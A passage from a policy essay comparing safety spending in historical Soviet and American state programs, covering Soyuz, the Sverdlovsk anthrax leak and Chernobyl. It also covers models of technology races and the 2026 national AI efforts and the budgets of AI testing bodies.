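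An investigating commission found that most of the people at the launch pad should have been in bunkers. The program therefore already knew how to protect them, but the man in charge was rushing the launch. Flights resumed within months, and the R-16 first flew successfully on February 2, 1961, according to *Nedelin catastrophe*. That was five months ahead of the original first-launch date, so there had been time to drain the missile and repair it safely without endangering that schedule. Exactly three years after the explosion, another missile accident at the same launch site also killed people. It involved a different missile, so it doesn't prove that secrecy had kept crews from learning.

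Vladimir Komarov flew Soyuz 1 in April 1967, three months after the Apollo 1 fire, and dedicated the flight to the upcoming fiftieth anniversary of the revolution. A second spacecraft, Soyuz 2, was supposed to dock with his in orbit. According to The Space Review, the State Commission took 45 minutes to recommend going ahead at its final meeting the night before launch. Earlier that day, Nikolai Kamanin, who oversaw the cosmonauts, had told Komarov that safety mattered most and that he could skip the docking if anything malfunctioned. The advice was sensible, but it left Komarov to manage the risk in orbit.

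Soyuz 1 developed many faults in flight, and controllers canceled the launch of Soyuz 2. When the Soyuz 1 pilot, Vladimir Komarov, returned, his main parachute did not open, and the crash killed him. The Space Review reports that investigators concluded the small parachute meant to pull out the main one probably had not pulled hard enough. Soyuz 2 had the same flaw, according to Space Odyssey Hub, so its three-man crew would probably have died too.

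The Soviet press reported the death and said that the parachute lines had twisted. Air & Space Magazine's *The First Fatal Spaceflight* notes that officials kept the details secret for decades, which encouraged rumors. The program still grounded crewed flights for 18 months and rebuilt the parachute system. The next Soyuz crew flew in October 1968, the same month as the first Apollo crew. The Soviet program accepted a delay almost as long as NASA's without a public inquiry to force it.

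Soviet engineers also spent money and gave up payload to protect crews. In 1971, three cosmonauts died when their Soyuz lost its air on the way home. The designers then reduced the crew from three to two to make room for pressure suits. In September 1983, an escape rocket pulled two cosmonauts away from a burning booster on the launch pad. The American Space Shuttle, already flying by then, had no comparable system. Every crewed launch put national prestige at stake, and a death was hard to hide, so the leadership had its own reasons to pay for these protections.

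### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

Hiding an accident was easier at Compound 19, a military microbiology base in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people. Anthrax spores escaped from the base in April 1979. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons program, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter. Biosafety Now's *Correcting The Congressional Testimony of Dr. David Morens* adds that the plant ran around the clock and that someone had removed the clogged filter at the end of a shift. This explanation is plausible but secondhand.

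*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) gives much stronger evidence of where and when the spores escaped. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team worked from gravestones, interviews, notes that local pathologists had kept, and a list of people whose families had received compensation. The team then worked out where 66 of the patients had probably been during the daytime in the first week of April, and placed 60 of them in a narrow zone about 4 kilometers long that began at the base.

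Several victims who lived and worked elsewhere had attended military classes inside the zone that began on Monday, April 2. Airport records showed that the wind blew along the zone for most of that day but rarely did so during the rest of the month. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometers away. The team estimated that less than a gram of spores could have caused the outbreak.

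A few people inside the base knew about the missing filters at the time, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*. The city's doctors did not confirm anthrax until April 11. Meselson and colleagues' published case list shows that at least 21 people had died by the end of that day. At least 27 others who died fell ill on April 12 or later, so they could have taken antibiotics for ten days or more before their first symptoms. A prompt warning from the base would probably have saved some of them.

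Civilian medical teams visited patients' homes and gave their families antibiotics, and clinics vaccinated about 80 percent of the 59,000 people they considered eligible. But the authorities also spent effort confiscating meat at checkpoints and warning people about sick animals, because the official explanation was tainted meat, which had not caused the outbreak.

The Soviet government had an unusually strong reason to lie, because the truth would have exposed a weapons program it had promised in the 1972 treaty to give up. The lie misled even experts for years. Documents at the National Security Archive show that Meselson doubted early American claims of a leak. After Soviet physicians presented their account in the United States in 1988, he and several future co-authors thought it plausible but wanted more evidence. They could not investigate in Sverdlovsk until 1992.

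### Chernobyl's known faults

The Soviet government chose the RBMK reactor for Chernobyl because its equipment was easier to get, although government planners had rated it the worst of three options on engineering and economic grounds. This history comes from a Soviet commission's study, which appears in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a revised account by the International Atomic Energy Agency's international safety advisory group.

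The design had two serious faults. First, when cooling water turned to steam, the chain reaction could speed up and make more steam. If reactivity rises by more than β, the share of neutrons that fission releases after a delay, the chain reaction can grow too fast to control. The designers had calculated that losing all the water would raise reactivity by about 2β at first and then shut the reactor down. Later calculations put the increase at about 5β. The fault came partly from trying to get more energy from each load of fuel.

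The second fault was in the control rods, which had graphite sections below the parts that absorbed neutrons. When operators reinserted a fully withdrawn rod, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the emergency shutdown, which took 18 seconds to insert the rods fully, could briefly increase the power.

| Date | Warning | What happened before the accident |
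|---|---|---|
| 1975 | An accident damaged a similar reactor at Leningrad | Officials blamed a manufacturing defect |
| 1976 | A ministry commission called for work on a faster shutdown system | Nobody installed one |
| Late 1983 | Tests at Ignalina and Chernobyl revealed the control rod fault | Designers proposed limits on withdrawing rods, but the plants' operating rules never included them |

Two state inspectors, Yevgeny Simonov and Yuri Laushkin, had also warned about the reactor in 1983. Russian Life's *Chernobyl* (2016) reports that they cited numerous problems at the plant and predicted a serious accident, but nobody listened. After the accident, a Soviet court sentenced Laushkin to two years in prison for negligence.

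The inspectors had little power. According to the *History* by Rostekhnadzor, the present Russian regulator, the government set up a nuclear safety inspectorate in 1972 under the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which was also responsible for developing the reactors. A separate state committee followed only in July 1983, months before Chernobyl's fourth reactor started up. The Soviet commission found that this committee still lacked legal authority, money and staff. In 1975, regulators had approved the plant's safety report, which listed no violations even though the design broke several of their rules.

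Responsibility for a repair was also divided. One ministry developed the reactor and another operated it, and the plant's managers could not change the design themselves. They were rewarded for meeting production targets, and a shutdown would have put those targets at risk.

On April 26, 1986, operators at Chernobyl's fourth reactor were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps. The reactor was running at much less power than the test plan required, and they had withdrawn nearly all the control rods. At 1:23:40 a.m., somebody pressed the emergency shutdown button. Three seconds later, alarms signaled a rapid rise in power, and the reactor exploded. Two workers died that night, and 28 people died of radiation sickness within months. Estimates of eventual cancer deaths range from thousands to tens of thousands.

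At a meeting in Vienna that August, Soviet experts blamed the operators and did not mention the control rod fault. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the international advisory group largely accepted their account. In 1992, the group put much more of the blame on the design. It found that some of the operators' supposed violations had broken no rule, and called it "reprehensible" that people had known about the rod fault for so long without correcting it. But it did not clear the operators, who had changed the test plan on the spot when they could not reach the intended power.

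Secrecy had made the operators more dangerous. They knew they should keep a minimum number of rods in the core, but they thought the purpose was to spread the power evenly. Nobody had told them that the emergency shutdown also depended on that minimum, or what had caused the Leningrad accident. Soviet plants had also failed to act on the lessons of Three Mile Island. Political rivalry had interrupted cooperation with the United States. The two countries exchanged information about reactor safety until the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and did not reopen discussions until after the 1985 summit, according to the NRC's *Melting Ice with the Peaceful Atom*.

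Within six weeks of the accident, Soviet officials announced measures to make the remaining reactors safer. Drawing mostly on ideas that had been available for years, engineers added neutron absorbers, kept the control rods partly inserted and later installed a shutdown system that worked in 2.5 seconds.

### How much secrecy explains

American officials also hid experiments from the public. They concealed the plutonium injections for decades, and the Army did not tell San Francisco that it was spraying the city with bacteria. In December 1949, Hanford released thousands of curies of radioactive iodine in an experiment that the public did not find out about until 1986.

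American delays could also be as long as Soviet ones. Sandia warned about unsafe bombs in 1974, and the government began modifying them in 1984. The Soviet ministry commission asked for work on a faster shutdown system in 1976, and engineers installed one after 1986. In both cases, few people outside the program knew enough to object. The AEC, by contrast, issued new cooling rules within eight months of its failed tests, less than a month after the story reached the front page. Three cases can't establish that outside scrutiny speeds repairs, especially since the repairs differed in cost and difficulty. A free press and an elected Congress watched NASA, but it kept launching Shuttles despite O-ring damage because outsiders did not know about the problem in time.

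The Soviet Union was also poorer, and some safety measures were expensive. A strong containment building would have reduced the radioactivity that escaped from Chernobyl, but the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* called such structures hugely expensive. Poverty is a much weaker explanation for why officials neglected cheap precautions. It would have cost very little to clear the R-16 launch pad, warn Sverdlovsk's doctors or tell reactor operators about the rods.

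The surviving evidence is biased. Historians know about these five cases because they ended badly, while a Soviet inspector who prevented an accident may have left no public record. The commission that exposed Chernobyl's design faults worked for the nuclear regulator, which had an interest in blaming the designers, although the commission also criticized the regulatory system. Mayak's radiation exposures are well documented partly because Russian and foreign scientists have studied them together for 30 years, as *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals* describes. There are no comparable records of what the Soviet programs spent on safety, so nobody can say whether they devoted a smaller share of their spending to it than the American programs did.

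## Which institutional features went with safety spending

The Soviet programs left no safety budgets to compare, and most American programs left only fragments. The record still shows which programs paid for protection and which put it off. Eight features might explain the difference:

- Mission: an accident would defeat the sponsor's own purpose.
- People: the sponsor valued the people in danger, for their skills or for its own prestige.
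- Number: officials had a measurable requirement to meet.
- Budget: safety had money that the program's managers could not redirect.
- Stop: safety staff could delay or stop work.
- Outsiders: Congress, courts, auditors or the press could examine the work.
- Accident: the program had recently had a serious accident or, for computers, an outage or break-in.
- Race: officials felt intense competitive pressure.

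A question mark in the table means the evidence is thin or the judgment could go either way. A dash means the feature doesn't apply.

| Case | Mission | People | Number | Budget | Stop | Outsiders | Accident | Race | Spending on protection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project plant workers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes | 0.1–0.24% of program on industrial medicine; engineering unknown | Few early injuries known |
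| AEC reactor safety research, 1965–71 | Part? | Part? | No | No | No | Part | No? | Part? | Fell from over $30 million to $23 million a year | Emergency cooling unproven |
| Naval Reactors | Yes | Yes | ? | No? | Yes | Part | No | Yes | Unknown | No reactor accident, by the Navy's count |
| Older nuclear weapons, 1968–84 | No | Part? | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Little until 1984 | No accidental nuclear explosion |
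| Apollo | Yes | Yes | Part | No | No? | Yes | From 1967 | Yes | Large, inside engineering | Three dead on the ground, none in flight |
| Space Shuttle, 1991–99 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Part? | Yes | No | No | Upgrades fell 61%, 1994–99 | No loss until 2003 |
| Air-defense computers, reliability | Yes | — | Yes | No | No | No? | Yes | Yes | A spare computer at every center | Built to run without a break |
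| Military computers, security, 1970–76 | No | — | No | Part | No | No | No? | Yes | Main project cut off in 1976 | Test teams always broke in |
| Detrick laboratory staff | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | Part | No | Yes | Yes | 25–30 safety staff by 1955 | 452 infections, fewer after new vaccines |
| Army releases of bacteria over cities | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | None known | One disputed death |
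| Genome ethics research | No | Part? | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Part | At least 5% of outside research | Influence hard to isolate |
| Nanotechnology risk research | No | Part? | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | About 5% in 2010, 2.4% in 2024 | Risks still uncertain |
| Soyuz crews, 1967–83 | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | ? | No | Yes | Yes | Amount unknown; gave up one seat of three | Four dead by 1971 |
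| Chernobyl-type reactors, 1975–86 | Part? | No? | Part | No | No | No | Yes | No? | Unknown; known faults left in place | Chernobyl |

The spending column mixes dollars, staff and equipment, so it can't rank the programs. Higher spending also didn't always come with better outcomes. The government spent little on fixing older nuclear weapons before 1984, and none of them caused an accidental nuclear explosion. NASA had begun to restore spending on Shuttle upgrades three years before it lost *Columbia*. The NSA is missing from the table because no published budget separates its two missions.

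### Four paired tests

The AEC and Naval Reactors worked with similar technology in the same years, and both had a dual mandate, so the mandate alone can't explain why the AEC cut research on emergency cooling while Rickover rejected reactors he didn't trust. The Navy's own crews were in danger, and Rickover had more power and a longer tenure than his AEC counterparts, but two cases aren't enough to tell which difference mattered most. Without a figure for the Navy's safety spending, we can compare only the two programs' decisions and accident records.

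The Air Force sponsored work on both computer reliability and computer security, and the Soviet Union was the rival in both cases. The Air Force paid for spare computers but let its main security project run out of money, partly because outages were easier to notice than stolen files. Nobody in 1976 knew how to build a large secure system, so some of the difference in spending may also reflect what money could buy at the time.

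The clearest comparison is between Detrick's workers and the public, because the Army program, the rival and the secrecy were the same for both. The Army protected and monitored its workers but did not warn the residents of San Francisco. Detrick could count infections among its staff only because it had decided to look for them, and the Army could have asked San Francisco's hospitals to watch for unusual infections. The sponsor's concern for a group's health therefore came before any measurement of its illnesses.

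The United States and the Soviet Union differed in wealth, law and much else besides outside scrutiny, so comparisons within the Soviet Union are more informative. The same government, with the same controlled press, gave up a seat on every Soyuz to make room for pressure suits but left villagers living beside a river contaminated with radioactive waste.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) describes an explanation from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr thought that autocracies and military organizations judge risk mainly by the danger to the regime, while democracies also weigh harm to individuals. His explanation fits the Soviet villages, and it also fits the American Army's tests, since a military organization inside a democracy made the decision.

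### Which features survive a counterexample

An institutional feature does not guarantee safety spending if a program had it and still cut or withheld the money, and it is not necessary if a program funded safety without it.

| Feature | Present, but money fell or didn't come | Absent, but money came |
|---|---|---|
| Mission depends on safety | Shuttle in the 1990s | Genome ethics research |
| Sponsor values the exposed people | Shuttle in the 1990s | No clear case |
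| Measurable requirement | Older nuclear weapons | Genome ethics research |
| Separate budget | NRC research in the 1980s | Apollo |
| Power to stop work | NRC research in the 1980s | Apollo |
| Outside scrutiny | Nanotechnology after 2010 | Soyuz |
| Recent accident | Older nuclear weapons after 1968 | Genome ethics research |

No feature guaranteed safety spending. But every program in the table that is known to have kept up its spending had either a mission that an accident would have defeated or a law that reserved the money. The AEC's research on ordinary reactors, the security kernel and nanotechnology risk research had neither, and all three lost funding. The effect of the exposed people's value is harder to test separately because the mission nearly always depended on those people. The air-defense computers carried no crew, which suggests that mission can be enough by itself.

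A measurable safety requirement did little to raise safety budgets unless it came with an order to spend, but it helped people who were already arguing for safety, such as Sandia's engineers and Wedum. Too few programs gave anyone the power to stop work for a real test of its effect, but that power seems to have affected designs more than budgets. For example, when Rickover replaced the sodium-cooled reactor on *Seawolf*, he removed a hazard that a larger safety staff would only have managed.

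NASA spent more on safety after its 1986 accident, and the Soviet Union redesigned Soyuz after the 1967 accident. The effect of accidents was often temporary, and it depended on people learning what had happened. Chernobyl's operators, for example, never learned what had happened in the 1975 accident at the Leningrad nuclear plant.

Competitive pressure did not always go with lower safety spending, contrary to the usual argument about races. NASA spent heavily on protecting crews during the Moon race and cut Shuttle upgrades after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Khlaaf and Myers West also point out that American researchers worked out the first risk thresholds for nuclear systems during the arms race. Pressure did the clearest damage when it led to rushed schedules, as with the R-16 missile and the first Atlas silos. Nearly every program in the table was racing someone, so the cases provide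 little evidence of how the same institutions would have behaved without a rival.

### A model of a race with two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled such a race mathematically. They had AI in mind but designed the model for any technology with a large advantage for whoever finishes first. Each team has a capability, drawn at random from a known range, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the higher score wins:

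**score = capability − safety**

**chance of disaster = 1 − winner's safety**

A team gets 1 if it wins and succeeds, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins and succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its enmity. A team with an enmity of 1 dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster, while a team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins.

Suppose capabilities can run from 0 to 1, Team A has 0.8, Team B has 0.5, and both know this. If A chose complete safety, its score would be −0.2 and B could easily beat it. A therefore lowers its safety until B has nothing to gain by going lower still:

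**A's safety = capability gap ÷ enmity**

At an enmity of 1, A's safety is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 percent. At an enmity of 0.5, A's safety is 0.6, and the chance falls to 40 percent. B accepts defeat in the second case because it expects a payoff of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 if A wins. To beat A's score of 0.2, B would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, and winning would then be worth less to it than losing. In a closer race, with B's capability at 0.7 and enmity at 1, A's safety would fall to 0.1 and the chance of disaster would rise to 90 percent.

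If each team knows only its own capability, the two-team formula becomes capability ÷ (1 + enmity). If neither team knows either capability, both choose 1 ÷ (2 × enmity), capped at 1. The table gives the chance of disaster for these two teams and the average over all possible pairs.

| What each team knows | A and B, enmity 1 | A and B, enmity 0.5 | All pairs, enmity 1 | All pairs, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
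| No capabilities | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own | 60% | 47% | 67% | 56% |
| Both | 70% | 40% | 67% | 42% |

Less enmity reduces the danger in every row. Ignorance is safest, because a team that doesn't know its position in the race can't tell whether cutting safety would help. Learning about the rival increases the danger for A and B when enmity is high and reduces it when enmity is low. If the teams know that one is far behind, the leader can be careful, but if they know the race is close, both cut safety.

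In this model the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck, so the result depends on how decisive the race is (how much a small lead improves the odds of winning). In their main example, knowing the rival's capability raised the danger only above a certain level of decisiveness. At that level, a lead of 0.1 on a capability scale of 0 to 1.44 wins about 65 percent of the time. In less decisive races, openness was safer than secrecy.

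Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile gap to illustrate the danger of secrecy. American officials built quickly because they wrongly thought they were behind, an account that fits the intelligence record well. The paper uses the space race to illustrate a dangerous contest between rivals who could see they were close. Sputnik made the United States hurry, but the race also produced Apollo's backup systems and thousands of engine tests. Emery-Xu and colleagues also argue that American spending on safety fell relative to performance as the atomic bomb became more certain. The Manhattan Project's published medical costs are totals, so we can't confirm a decline from them.

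### When rivals can respond to each other

Teams in these models choose their level of safety once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can instead speed up or pause at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, and it ends both firms' profits. Both firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high enough, racing is no longer stable and the leader pauses out of self-interest. At intermediate risk, either pattern can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

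Secrecy is harmful in this model because it lets a firm build a lead before its rival notices and responds. The apparent conflict with Armstrong and colleagues arises because teams in their model cannot respond to each other's moves. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a similar result for dangerous technologies. Each firm would stop if it knew the other had stopped, but poor monitoring leaves both waiting for the other to give up first.

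Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons for a company to hurry: it wants to win the prize, and it bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In an illustrative scenario with three companies, a shared limit on research stretches a critical 18-month period to 69 months and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent. Restraint by one company achieves much less because its rivals slow down only partly. These figures depend on assumed inputs, including the 75 percent.

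Evidence on how people behave in such races is still limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between a safe step and a faster, better-paid unsafe one. Unsafe steps raised a player's own risk of a setback after winning, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had predicted fewer unsafe choices at 90 percent than at 60, but found no significant difference.

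The researchers then looked for other patterns among 338 participants. People were more likely to choose the unsafe step after their rival had done so, and tended to choose it more often when they were behind. Because the researchers found these patterns after their predictions had failed, another experiment needs to confirm them. The patterns match the historical cases in which managers took risks to catch up with a schedule.

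### Spending cheaper safety on speed

Better safety technology may not reduce risk if a program uses it to go faster. Modeling Cooperation, a group that studies technology races, explains this in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, drawing on work by Robert Trager and others. Suppose a program runs at a speed of 10, and each unit of speed adds 1 percentage point to its risk of disaster, for a total of 10 percent. A new method then halves the risk at every speed. If the program stays at 10, its risk falls to 5 percent, but if it speeds up to 20 to stay ahead of a rival, its risk returns to 10 percent.

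Safety improvements are more likely to have a lasting benefit when a program is already going about as fast as it can. The program then has little room to speed up, so the improvements mostly reduce risk. Small improvements may help least when developers are already fairly careful, since these developers have the most room to speed up.

NASA's O-rings are an example of protection encouraging risk. Each booster joint had a backup ring, which would have counted as safety spending. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) write in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that confidence in the backup contributed to the decision to launch *Challenger* in the cold. The first ring then failed, which led the second to fail.

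Subsidizing the safer competitor can also backfire. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, calculated how competitors would divide their spending between safety and performance as the price of computing changed. In their calculations, subsidizing a much more careful competitor often improved safety, but subsidizing one that was only somewhat more careful could often do harm.

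### Where safety did not cost performance

The model by Armstrong and colleagues subtracts safety from capability, so every gain in safety makes a team less likely to win. The historical cases contradict this assumption more than any other in the model. Hanford could not have run its separation plants for long without shielding. Detrick's shortage of safety cabinets held up its research. A submarine reactor that failed at sea endangered both the crew and the mission.

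Accidents also cost time, as NASA found after the Apollo 1 fire and again after *Challenger*. Suppose skipping a test saves 2 months but adds a 15 percent chance of an accident that stops the program for 20:

**expected delay from skipping = 0.15 × 20 = 3 months**

Skipping the test makes the program slower on average. It would save time on average only if the added chance of an accident were below 10 percent. A team that is one month behind might still skip the test, because doing so gives it an 85 percent chance of gaining the 2 months it needs to win. A race can therefore tempt a team to cut safety even when doing so slows its program on average.

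Particular design decisions can force a choice between safety and capability, although safety as a whole doesn't conflict with capability. Insensitive explosive would have reduced the range or yield of the Navy's W88 warhead, and every extra safety switch in a bomb is another part that can fail.

The models also assume that disaster hurts every competitor equally. Only the feared ignition of the atmosphere would clearly have done so. The other accidents mostly killed the sponsor's own workers, crews or neighbors, and spending depended heavily on which of these groups was in danger. The basic model also assumes that teams know how much risk they are taking, but the Shuttle's managers did not.

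### Are serious accidents inevitable?

Safety spending is worth less if some technologies will eventually fail whatever their operators do. After Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some will, in what became known as normal accident theory. He thought serious accidents were inevitable in systems with both interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling, meaning that a failure spreads faster than people can understand it. He also thought backup equipment could make the problem worse by adding complexity.

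Some of the American cases support Perrow's view. Safety parts blocked the coolant in the reactor near Detroit, and a loose nut defeated the safety switches on four bombs. The political scientist Scott Sagan collected many such near misses with nuclear weapons and saw them as evidence for Perrow's view.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied organizations that did dangerous work with few accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) examined flight operations on aircraft carriers. These high-reliability researchers attribute safety to technical skill, constant attention to small problems, and a willingness to let the people who know most make urgent decisions. Among the state-led programs, the Navy's reactors are probably the best support for this explanation. They ran for 7,000 reactor-years without an accident,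 and the chance of that would have been less than 5 percent if the accident risk had been above about 1 in 2,300 per reactor-year.

Leveson and colleagues find faults in both Perrow's theory and the high-reliability research. Perrow's theory predicts high accident rates for airliners and nuclear weapons, which have had low ones, and lower rates for mining, which has always been dangerous. Perrow admitted he might have judged an industry's complexity partly by how often it had accidents. The high-reliability researchers may have chosen easier systems than they thought. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart and divide the sky into separate sectors, which gives them time to correct mistakes. The aircraft carriers the researchers studied were operating in peacetime, when a pilot usually had somewhere else to land.

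High-reliability researchers also studied units that may not have been typical. *Organizing for Reliability* notes that flight operations are only one of a carrier's many tasks. Good habits can also disappear quickly. In 2001, the submarine *Greeneville* surfaced under a Japanese fishing-school ship and sank it, killing nine people. According to APSF (2003), a patient-safety newsletter, crew members didn't question their captain, though their jobs required it, and the submarine went from a high-reliability organization to a low-reliability one within hours.

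The record of American nuclear weapons fits either theory, because Sagan's near misses could mean that the safeguards worked or that the country was lucky. If 200 weapons had been in serious accidents without a nuclear explosion, we could say with 95 percent confidence only that the risk of one was below about 1.5 percent per weapon (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). That bound is 15,000 times the limit the Defense Department set in 1968.

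Leveson and colleagues prefer a third approach, which is to remove hazards from the design before relying on backups or vigilant staff. They consider backups among the most expensive and least effective protections. A program that removes a hazard early may therefore spend less on safety than one that guards against it for decades. Rickover both rejected hazardous designs and trained crews intensively, so his record doesn't show which mattered more.

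### How far the comparison can be trusted

Eight yes-or-no features can combine in 256 ways, and the table has only 14 cases. The cases aren't independent, either. The AEC, the Air Force and the Army each appear more than once, and Milton Shaw took Rickover's methods to the AEC. Anyone filling in the table also knows how each program ended, which may influence the entries, much as accident rates may have influenced Perrow's view of complexity.

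Famous programs are a biased sample. Historians write about projects that succeeded spectacularly or killed people, while a modest program that spent sensibly on safety and had no accidents may have left few records besides its accounts. Missing budgets also bias the evidence toward set-asides, which produce a clear figure every year, while the larger amount Apollo spent on safety within its engineering work is debatable.

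Accidents make it especially hard to judge whether safety spending works. Someone comparing programs in 1990 would have found high safety spending at NASA four years after *Challenger* and might have concluded that the money did no good. NASA had also changed its hardware and its organization since the accident, so we can't tell from the safe flights that followed which change helped.

A better test would compare similar programs before and after one of them gained a safety budget that no accident had prompted. The genome set-aside comes closest, since Watson announced it before the project had harmed anyone, but it paid for research on ethics and law, and there were no accidents for it to prevent.

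## National AI efforts and what carries over to them

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 with an executive order that compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The Manhattan Project set out to build one new device, but the Department of Energy, which runs the Genesis Mission, mainly pays scientists to use AI in their research. Private companies build the most capable general-purpose models. Other governments have also left most of that work to companies, so public money for AI safety goes largely to testing products that companies designed.

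### The Genesis Mission

The mission's goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the order required the department to connect the country's supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data through a single AI platform. A budget law had already provided $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI and $115 million for AI work at the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons.

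In July 2026, the Department of Energy chose 278 projects for its Genesis Mission. The department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists 168 led by universities, 87 by national laboratories, 19 by companies and 4 by nonprofits. The researchers also get access to AI models from industry partners. In October, the department added 12 larger awards worth $159 million, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). They include work on fusion reactors, enzymes and particle physics.

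Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the mission, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. Even if they spent it all in one year, that would be about 6 percent of the $84 billion Belfield calculated for an AI program on the Manhattan Project's scale.

Some of the money may come at the expense of other science. Overall federal research funding is set to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The president's request would cut the Energy Department's Office of Science from $8.25 billion to $7.14 billion and move $1.2 billion to a new Office of AIQ, for AI and quantum technology. The House spending bill would instead raise the Office of Science to $8.53 billion and give the new office nothing, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of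 Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. Darío Gil, the mission's director, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). In June, AGU (2026), a society of earth and space scientists, reported that congressional appropriators support the mission but have asked for more detail about its costs.

### The bodies that test models

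The main American body for testing AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. For fiscal 2026, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement but only "up to" $10 million of it through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*.

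The president has asked for $27 million for CAISI in 2027. About $11 million of the increase would pay for evaluating American and foreign models for capabilities, vulnerabilities and national security threats. Another $5 million would go to research and published evaluations, partly to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values." The request describes CAISI's expansion as a way to achieve American "technological and marketplace dominance." CAISI therefore has something like the AEC's dual mandate, although its budget is far smaller and it doesn't build the technology. NIST joined the Genesis Mission in August through two centers that apply AI to manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026).

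In October 2026, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a 120-day task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, which reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The other members named so far include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Trump said the task force would keep America in the lead and protect Americans' interests. A week earlier, he had announced that AI companies had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves.

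The government also sees some models before the public does. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would share their top models up to 30 days before release. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. The legal publication Lawfare describes the result in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

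### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain's AI Security Institute opened in 2023 and tests leading companies' models under voluntary agreements. In 2025, it reported a budget of £66 million a year, roughly eight times what Congress allowed CAISI for 2026, although the American economy is many times larger. The institute can publish its findings and advise ministers, but it can't block a model's release.

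On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, his office said the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Britain will promote it during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The proposal sets out principles but does not yet commit any country to spend money on safety.

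The European Union has stronger legal powers. Its AI Act lets the European Commission demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate it, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules and also promotes European AI, so it too has a dual mandate. In February 2025, the Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion in public and private investment for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centers.

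In early 2025, China set up a state fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) to invest in AI companies. That August, its "AI Plus" plan called for spreading AI through industry, science and government. Companies must assess the security of public chatbots and then register them with the internet regulator. The assessments cover political content as well as other hazards, so even their full cost would not measure safety spending.

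### What share goes to safety

The table gives a rough safety share for part of the American budget, counting only CAISI as safety. For 2027, the president requested $73 million for AI at NIST, including CAISI, and $655.2 million for AI at the National Science Foundation, a total of $728.2 million. The table also shows how the share would change under two other proposals for CAISI's funding, both from Representative Jay Obernolte. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that his bill would authorize $20 million a year and that he offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise this to $100 million.

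| CAISI's funding | $ millions | Share of AI money at NIST and the science foundation | Share if the Office of AIQ is included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte's bill | 20 | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| President's request | 27 | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Withdrawn amendment | 100 | 12.5% | 5.0% |

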